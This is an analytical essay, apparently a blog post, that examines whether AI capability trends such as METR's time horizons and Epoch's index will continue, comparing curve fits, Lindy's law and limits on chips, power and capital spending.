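The first case on Alexander's list is a paper that predicted a plateau in METR's time horizons shortly before a new model exceeded the prediction. His cases show that forecasters sometimes predict a plateau too early, but he chose them for that reason, just as Brooks chose the iPod because its trend collapsed. To find out how often trends continue, researchers have to test forecasts on every trend in a large set.

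### Forecasts tested on dozens of technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasting to test six formulas for forecasting technological progress, which they measured by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. They had 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They chose a past year, fitted each formula only to the data before it, forecast the cost in every later year, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They then repeated this for other starting years.

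One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, proposed in 1936, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and in most cases the two laws' forecast errors were similar in size and direction.

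The laws performed so similarly because production itself grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Under Wright's law, cost then also falls by a constant percentage a year. The data therefore cannot show whether costs fall because time passes or because people make more of the product. If production is the cause, costs will stop falling exponentially once production stops growing exponentially. AI forecasts have the same weakness, because developers used more and more chips and money as capability rose.

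A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. For the other formulas, the square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by about 2.5% for each extra year ahead. For example, using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of about five.

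Farmer and Lafond then asked how quickly errors should grow. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. From six years of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. The expected squared error, in units of the technology's own yearly variation, is:

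(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from future shocks, which would cause forecast errors even if the forecaster knew the true trend exactly. The τ²/m term comes from small errors in the estimated trend, which add up over the years ahead but are smaller when the estimate uses more data.

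When a forecast is based on seven yearly changes, its typical error ten years ahead is about three times its error two years ahead. These errors are in the logarithm, so tripling the error cubes the factor by which the forecast is wrong. If two-year forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of two, ten-year forecasts will be wrong by a factor of about eight. Real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that tend to run in the same direction for several years.

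These results are fairly encouraging for extrapolation, since trends sometimes broke but not often enough to make the forecasts useless. Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for progress to fall short of forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that it was only slightly slower than forecast. But technologies that improved faster also varied more from year to year, so anything that improves as fast as AI should be harder to predict.

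The sample probably makes trends look a little more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it had improved, so one that improved for ten years and then got worse might have been left out. Nuclear power, whose costs rose, was among the 13 they excluded. Many of the chemical series also stop around 1972, when their source book was published, so any later plateau is missing. Farmer and Lafond report that leaving out various technologies barely changed their results. But all the tests concern unit costs, and nobody has run a comparable test on dozens of measures of capability.

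### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Alexander recommends Lindy's law as a simpler method for people who don't trust anyone's model of AI progress. The law says that something that has lasted a certain time will, on average, last about that long again. For example, if a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, a passer-by is very unlikely to arrive in the final hour before the next eruption. Most people date the current era of AI, in which companies improve models mainly by making them larger, from 2019. That makes it seven years old, so Alexander expects about seven more years and gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

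His figure follows if an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in the trend's life:

- The trend lasts more than t years in total only if its first seven years make up less than 7/t of its life. The chance of that is 7/t.
- The chance that it lasts at least two more years, or nine in total, is 7/9. The chance that it ends sooner is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.
- The chance falls to one half when t is 14. The median is therefore seven more years.
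- The average remaining life is at least the sum of the chances of surviving each further year: 7/8 + 7/9 + 7/10 and so on. This sum grows without limit, so the average is infinite.

Alexander writes both "on average" and "median", but his 22% chance of the trend ending within two years is correct only if seven more years is the median. Cook, in *Beethoven, The Beatles, and Beyoncé*, gives the general formula for the Pareto distribution, which Alexander assumes. Something that has already lasted b years has an expected total life of bc/(c − 1), where a larger c makes long lives rarer. Alexander's calculation uses c = 1, so the formula divides by zero and the average is infinite. For the average to be seven more years, c would have to be 2. The chance of the trend ending within two years would then be 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median would be less than three more years. WordDisk's *Lindy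 effect* reports that Iddo Eliazar has proposed stating Lindy's law with the median, which avoids the infinite average.

The start date matters just as much, and Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. The table shows what his version of the rule gives for three possible start dates.

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance it ends within two years | Chance it lasts ten more |
|---|---|---|---|
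| 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 | 13% | 58% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% | 41% |
| 2024, the first "reasoning" models | 2 | 50% | 17% |

Each row describes a different trend. A reader can choose an early start date to estimate whether AI will keep improving at all, but estimating whether it will keep its present doubling time means starting from the last change of pace, which may be recent. Even with Alexander's own date, the rule gives a less than 50% chance that growth will last the ten more years a venture investor might need.

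The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. Most people hear about a trend only once it has become large, so a typical observer may encounter it near its end. Von Foerster's curve for world population fits the data well from 1600 onwards, according to the demographer Dalkhat Ediev in Tiroler Tageszeitung, so in 1960 the trend was about 360 years old. Alexander's rule would have given it a 1.4% chance of ending within five years, but the growth rate peaked at about that time. One failure can't refute a probability, but people who understood the causes of the trend could have predicted its end better than the rule did.

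Lindy's law may apply even to a trend that gets harder to sustain every year. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the effect can appear even when the risk of ending is constant or rising, as long as nobody knows how large the risk is, because surviving for a long time is then evidence that the risk was small to begin with. Ord also notes that experiments have confirmed the effect for some kinds of things and not for others. Nobody seems to have tested it on exponential trends in technology.

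The most serious problem is that people know something about the limits. The physicist J. Richard Gott used the same rule to predict how long many different things would last. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* points out that the rule gave Gott himself, at age 46, a one-in-three chance of living past 139. Nobody would believe that, because everyone knows roughly how long people live.

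What people know about AI can likewise make an end to the trend more or less likely than Alexander's rule implies. If the trend is fivefold annual growth in training compute, the rule gives it a 15% chance of lasting another forty years, by which time one year's training could need the Sun's entire output. An early end is less likely because data centres already under construction will add computing power for a year or two. Alexander accepts that a good model of the causes beats Lindy's law, and recommends the law only to people without one. His 22% is a reasonable starting point for them, but anyone who knows how fast the supply of chips, power and money can grow should revise it.

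## Curves fitted to measured AI capability

Measurements of AI capability cover a much shorter period than those of microchips or world population. METR's time horizons begin with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, and by late 2025 only about fifteen models had set a new record. Researchers have fitted exponential, sigmoid and hyperbolic curves to these few points. Several of the curves fit the past data well but give different forecasts.

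### How METR turns test results into a trend

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, each labelled with the time a skilled person needs for it. A model attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail. As METR (2026) explained in a research note that March, it then assumes that the model's chance of success follows this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

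Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task from a large group of similar tasks, so that no group dominates the result.

For example, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of that length, and 80% of the time on tasks of only about 70 minutes. These figures imply that each doubling of task length cuts its odds of success by about a third. The odds are 4 to 1 at 70 minutes, 3 to 2 at 6 hours and even at 12 hours.

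METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a doubling time of about seven months. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on the data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
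|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first five values come from Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January. The doubling time is shorter when the fitted line starts later. It is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

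The fitted curve also depends on the tasks used. For version 1.1 of its time-horizon estimates, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. The software had slightly penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length for a strong model and at a shorter one for a weak model. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the 131-day doubling time.

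Other reasonable choices change the estimate more. When METR used only its private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the model had done so well on a handful of public tasks. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on those tasks. In another check, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. This improved the model's results but reduced its horizon to 9 hours, because its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved the 50% point to longer tasks.

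The human times are rough too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true length. It has probably overestimated the tasks labelled as longest by the most, and correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. A 40% cut would set the trend back by only about three months, but errors of this size in the last few points make it very hard to tell whether the line has started to bend.

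The measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks. Version 1.1 of the suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people completed timed runs of only five, and METR estimated the length of the other 26. No task is longer than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The last row of the table is therefore a lower bound and can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down that spring.

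### The trend in Epoch's index

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a gain of about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. Epoch's data show a gain of about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. The best public score rose at roughly the same rate from August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, to September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

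A gain of 14 points a year would mean that METR's horizon doubles every 130 days, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling. METR's own figure since 2023 is 131 days. The match is only weak confirmation because the rule came from comparing the two measures, but it suggests that the horizon trend isn't just a quirk of METR's tasks.

Progress inside Anthropic may have sped up again. METR studied the company's internal research for 11 weeks and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

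The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. Someone looking only at public models could have argued for that, he writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't easily check his conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also said 1.9 might be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

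### A sigmoid through the same points

In February 2026 Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani challenged METR's exponential in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that a sigmoid would put it far in the future.

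Their sigmoid also fit the data better than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and the measurements, was 27.37, compared with 339.93 for the exponential. They measured the gaps in minutes, so the typical miss was about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential.

Whether the curves are fitted to minutes or to their logarithm largely determines which one fits best. A 10% error on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, which adds 324 to the sum of squares. A 10% error on GPT-4's horizon, which was 5.4 minutes on the old task suite, adds only 0.3. The fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, while METR's fit in logarithms gives a 10% error the same weight at every horizon length.

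If METR's curve had matched the other fourteen models perfectly and missed Codex-Max by 71 minutes, its mean squared error would still have been about 340. METR's estimate for Codex-Max was 173 minutes, with a confidence interval from 81 to 411, so a curve that missed the estimate by 71 minutes in either direction would be well within the interval.

The early models hardly constrain the sigmoid. A logistic curve has to be very steep to pass its midpoint at about 100 minutes in June 2025 and reach 173 minutes in November. That curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than half a minute in March 2023. This is too low by a factor of more than ten, but the difference is only about five minutes, so it barely affects the error.

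Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they fitted their sigmoid to minimise errors in minutes and METR did not fit its curve that way. They also fitted a more flexible exponential model, which includes METR's curve as a special case, to the individual passes and failures. Its error in minutes was 2,874.67, more than eight times that of METR's simpler curve, which shows how much the choice of what to fit matters.

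Ge and colleagues tested each curve on the same models they had used to fit it, so all these errors are in-sample. This kind of test favors curves with more adjustable numbers, and the sigmoid has three while the exponential has two. They thought 15 models were too few to hold enough back for a proper test.

### The ceiling and what happened next

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which here falls on 6 June 2025. The record-setting models on either side of that date were o3, with a time horizon of 94 minutes on the old suite, and Grok 4, with 109 minutes. The curve's value at the inflection point must therefore be near 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling around 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

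Opus 4.5 had probably already passed the ceiling. METR added that model to its chart in December 2025, a month after Ge and colleagues' data end and seven weeks before the date on their paper. Its horizon on the old task suite was 289 minutes, but the confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes includes values below the ceiling. METR added Opus 4.6 eleven days after the paper's date, and its corrected horizon is more than three times the ceiling. Mythos Preview's horizon, at 16 hours or more, is nearly five times the ceiling. Alexander's list begins with this failed plateau.

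The newer figures come from the revised suite, which gave some models longer horizons. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the three-hour ceiling by the same proportion would put it at about five hours. Opus 4.6 is still well above that on METR's main estimate and on the private tasks alone. Some estimates fell to about five hours, but only when METR combined the private tasks with a correction for noisy human times. A plateau at three hours is therefore very unlikely to have been right, but the margin is less certain than it appears from the headline figures.

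The first new data after the dispute were well above both curves. METR's original exponential, doubling every seven months from Codex-Max's 173 minutes, would have given a horizon of under four hours in February 2026.

### One wave for the models and one for reasoning

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which explains why growth might look exponential for years and then stop. They divided capability into two parts. "Base" capability comes from training on more data with larger models. "Reasoning" comes from further training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. In their model the parts multiply:

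horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base capability and reasoning each follow a sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the sizes of their contributions. Reasoning is zero for AI models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Its error in minutes was 203.69, worse than the single sigmoid's, but Ge and colleagues had again fitted the model to passes and failures rather than to minutes.

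Multiplying the parts is reasonable, since step-by-step reasoning is useless to a model that knows nothing. They also proved a theorem about the product of several sigmoids. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates. In the theorem's simplified units, a sigmoid grows at a rate of about 1 when it is far below its inflection point and about 0 when it is far above. With three evenly spaced sigmoids, the total rate starts near 3 and falls to about 2, then 1, then 0 as each sigmoid passes its inflection point. After the last inflection point, the product can grow at most fourfold more.

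Ge and colleagues describe the middle stage as exponential growth with a shrinking base. That isn't really exponential, because the doubling time keeps getting longer. In the example, it rises to 1.5 times its original length after the first inflection point and three times after the second. METR's doubling times have become shorter, so the data don't look like the theorem's middle stage. The fitted model avoids this mismatch by switching reasoning on partway through, a step the theorem doesn't include.

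The theorem also assumes a fixed list of technologies. In Burg and Ausubel's six waves of chip density, engineers kept adding to the list, so growth continued for decades even though each wave levelled off. Ge and colleagues accept this. They think forecasting AI depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and they leave that question to people who know the field. But a model with only two sigmoids will always predict a plateau, so the plateau in their forecast comes from that assumption and not from the 15 data points.

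They write that their goal is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own," and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The later version, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract keeps the same modest aim and adds a call for better ways of testing AI forecasts. They are right that the exponential forecasts are fragile. METR's straight line fits the logarithms of the horizons very closely, with an R² of 0.98, but any curve that rises steadily through a several-thousandfold increase will have a high R².

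### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

The difficulty goes deeper than the choice of curve. On a logistic curve, the present value is always:

value = early exponential, extended to today × (1 − value/ceiling)

At half the ceiling, the curve is therefore 50% below the exponential it started on. METR's error bars span a factor of two, so a single model's result would fall clearly outside them only around the inflection point, when half the growth in hours has happened. Combining results from several models would show a slowdown sooner, but not much sooner if their errors are large.

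Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and still appears to be on trend. That would be consistent with a ceiling of 32 hours or one of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. If the horizon doubles every four months, growing from 32 to 2,000 hours would take about two years. Deciding which ceiling is more likely requires evidence from outside the curve.

Epidemiologists had the same problem in the first months of Covid-19. Mario Castro and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a 2020 paper, *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*. Schrittwieser's defense of AI forecasts by comparison with Covid therefore also counts against anyone who claims to know when the growth will end. Epidemiologists at least knew that the ceiling couldn't exceed the number of people, while nobody has a comparable figure for the time horizon.

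The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve always falls, so its doubling time can't shorten. If time horizons really have doubled faster since 2024 than before, a single logistic curve can't describe the whole record. In that case, either growth is superexponential or something new started around 2024.

### Eight curves tested on later models

Epoch AI looked for such a change in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It used four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. To each it fitted eight curves:

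- a single straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a straight line with at most one bend
- five curves that steepen over time, from a very gentle one to a hyperbola

On the logarithm of the horizon, a straight line means ordinary exponential growth, and the steepening curves are superexponential.

Epoch AI, unlike Ge and colleagues, judged the curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured the errors on later ones, then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the process. The main test was how well a curve predicted the following six months. Epoch also checked whether dropping a single model or a short stretch of data would change which curve performed best.

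The two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. One remaining candidate is the hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, so a good score over six months is very weak evidence of how a curve will perform over ten years.

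The two-line result is also easier to find in hindsight, because there were no reasoning models on the market to fit a line to before September 2024. Epoch adds that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that arrived within a few months. Developers began to let models use more computation on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeded.

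WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suspects that developers haven't trained for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

None of the eight curves levels off. The line with one bend could have turned downwards, but the study wasn't designed to look for a sigmoid. The study is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024, and it shows no slowdown up to spring 2026. It is also consistent with the idea that reasoning is a second wave of progress with its own limit. Epoch and Ge et al. agree that reasoning models drove the recent growth but project it forward differently, and the data available in early 2026 fitted both projections.

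### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

All of these fits to METR's data assume that its horizons are sound. The Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

METR's formula treats every doubling of the time a task takes a human as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it, then fitted a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. For most of the range the curve is close to a straight line, as METR assumes. But between about 2 and 30 minutes it is nearly flat, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is not much harder for an AI than a two-minute one.

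The improvement an AI needs to increase its horizon tenfold therefore depends on where it starts. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes only a small improvement, because it crosses the flat stretch, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's formula on all twelve of their measures. Most of the gain in accuracy came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results.

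METR's published trend holds up quite well despite this. Nguyen and Fithian calculated an ability score for each model without using human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. By drawing a straight line through the flat stretch, METR seems to have measured ability rather accurately but converted some of it into minutes incorrectly. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their scores, like Epoch's index, rise by similar steps, and the growth is exponential only after conversion into hours.

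The conversion between task difficulty and human time matters more for the future than for the past, because nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond about 30 hours. If it again rises slowly over some range, horizons could jump from days to weeks after a small improvement in ability. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall while ability kept growing at its old pace. Either would look like a dramatic change on METR's chart, and anyone fitting a sigmoid or hyperbola to the chart would mistake it for a change in AI progress.

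### Tasks that a computer can mark

METR has since tried to extend its measurements, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This counts against Ge and colleagues' second model, in which growth levels off from July.

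The update also includes open-ended work, on which the models did much worse. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, as in programming and mathematics, and nearly all the tests behind the fitted curves are of that kind. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found has the same limitation.

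METR found similar exponential growth in a separate study of fields outside its own task suite, though the starting levels were very different. It also found that success rates dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Capability on messy work could be lower and still grow at the same rate, so these results alone don't show that progress there is slower.

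In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI capability is growing more slowly on real work than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Naam uses data that OpenAI released about its own staff's work with AI. The length of real research task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations implied. These data are a better test of usefulness than another benchmark, because real work is closer to what an employer pays for. But they cover one company for four months, in which METR's trend since 2023 would predict only about one doubling of task length.

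## How long the inputs can keep growing

The capability curve doesn't show where growth will stop, so we need to look at the computing power, better methods and data that developers put into their models, and at the money that pays for them. The trend can probably continue if all of these inputs keep growing at their current pace, but if one slows, another has to speed up to compensate.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year. These two trends roughly account for the growth in compute, since 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, has perhaps tripled every year. Multiplying the growth in compute by the growth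 in efficiency gives "effective compute" that grows about 15-fold a year.

### Training runs are growing faster than the chip supply

Epoch AI gives the fivefold figure a 90% confidence interval of four to six, but companies have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, dates from that year.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Training runs can outgrow the chip supply for a while if they last longer or use a larger share of the world's chips, but both have limits.

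The length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to reach that limit around 2027, give or take two years. Without longer runs, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

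Developers can also move chips from other work to training. Final training runs account for only a minority of what companies spend on compute for research and development, so developers have room to do this, but only once.

The last source of additional computing power for leading AI labs is the chips that other companies now use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share at 15% to 20% of the AI computing power operating at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. At those rates, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five.

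It could happen sooner. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to that rate. Two companies that together started with 20% of the stock and expanded their holdings fourfold a year would then need every AI chip in the world in less than three and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop at that point, since companies would still be adding chips and improving their methods. But the leading companies' compute could no longer grow faster than the world's total.

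### Chips, electricity and waiting times

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found it technically feasible for training compute to keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. That is faster than the spread of mobile phones at its peak in the 1980s (twofold a year) or the growth of genome sequencing after 2008 (3.3-fold). The study considered limits from electricity, chip manufacturing, data and a "latency wall", which exists because some steps in training have to wait for others to finish.

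A later report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, estimates that the largest models of 2030 would need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing, as well as gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, though Epoch AI says the conclusions are its authors' own. Both studies show that the growth is possible, but that doesn't mean anyone will pay for it.

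*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* predicted that power would run short first, followed by chip manufacturing. In 2025 the output of AI chips depended mainly on advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and on high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the processors were not the bottleneck. Shortages also raise prices, so some of the growth in spending buys no extra compute. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Meta attributed an increase in its spending forecast partly to more expensive components, as International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports.

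Electricity use has grown quickly too. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 in Memphis holds the record, with the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the same pace, the record would be about 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by then. Another site might reach 6 million by that date, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the candidates must already be under construction.

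These waits get longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, sets out the steps:

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
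| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the time a compute expansion takes. Investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so longer waits slow growth. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that to about 2035.

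The predicted slowdown has not appeared so far. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Builders can also finish faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The argument about waiting times still seems sound for chip factories, which take longer than that to build, but investors were evidently less cautious than assumed.

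### Nine years to the size of the world economy

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure of about $410 billion in 2025. After their first-quarter results they planned about $725 billion for 2026, a rise of 77%. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their October guidance to between $720 billion and $740 billion, a rise of 78% at the midpoint. The table continues that growth and compares it with a world economy of about $120 trillion a year.

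| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 2% |
| 2030 | $7.3 trillion | 6% |
| 2032 | $23 trillion | 19% |
| 2033 | $41 trillion | 34% |
| 2035 | $131 trillion | 109% |

At this rate, four companies' annual spending would exceed world output within nine years. If world output grew by 5% a year in money terms, this would take less than a year longer. The limit comes earlier, because some output has to go to food and other necessities. The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything from houses to railways, and the four companies would need all of that by 2033.

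The growth rate of spending therefore has to fall a long way within a few years, and forecasters already expect it to start falling. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, a rise of about 37%. Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion from five companies, according to Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026). Growth of 78% would take the four alone to $1.3 trillion. But these forecasts may well be too low, because the four companies planned in January 2026 to spend about $640 billion that year and had added roughly $90 billion by July.

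Cash is already getting tight. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' capital expenditure was 93% higher than in the same months of 2025, while the cash from their operations was only 24% higher, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). In the latest quarter, the same four and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Microsoft was the only one of the five whose operations brought in enough to cover its spending.

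A company can't increase its spending several times faster than its income for long unless lenders and shareholders keep making up the difference. Companies can borrow, so this limit doesn't force an immediate stop. They have also promised much of the money already. Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September. But in a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months.

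Slower spending growth would also slow the growth of compute. If spending on chips grew by 37% a year and each dollar bought 1.49 times as much performance as the year before, the computing power bought each year would still double. But for the leading companies' compute to keep growing fourfold a year after they had used up everyone else's chips, AI capital expenditure would have to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy.

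### Better methods

Algorithmic efficiency might make up for slower growth in compute, but nobody has measured it well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Epoch's researchers had earlier published a similar estimate.

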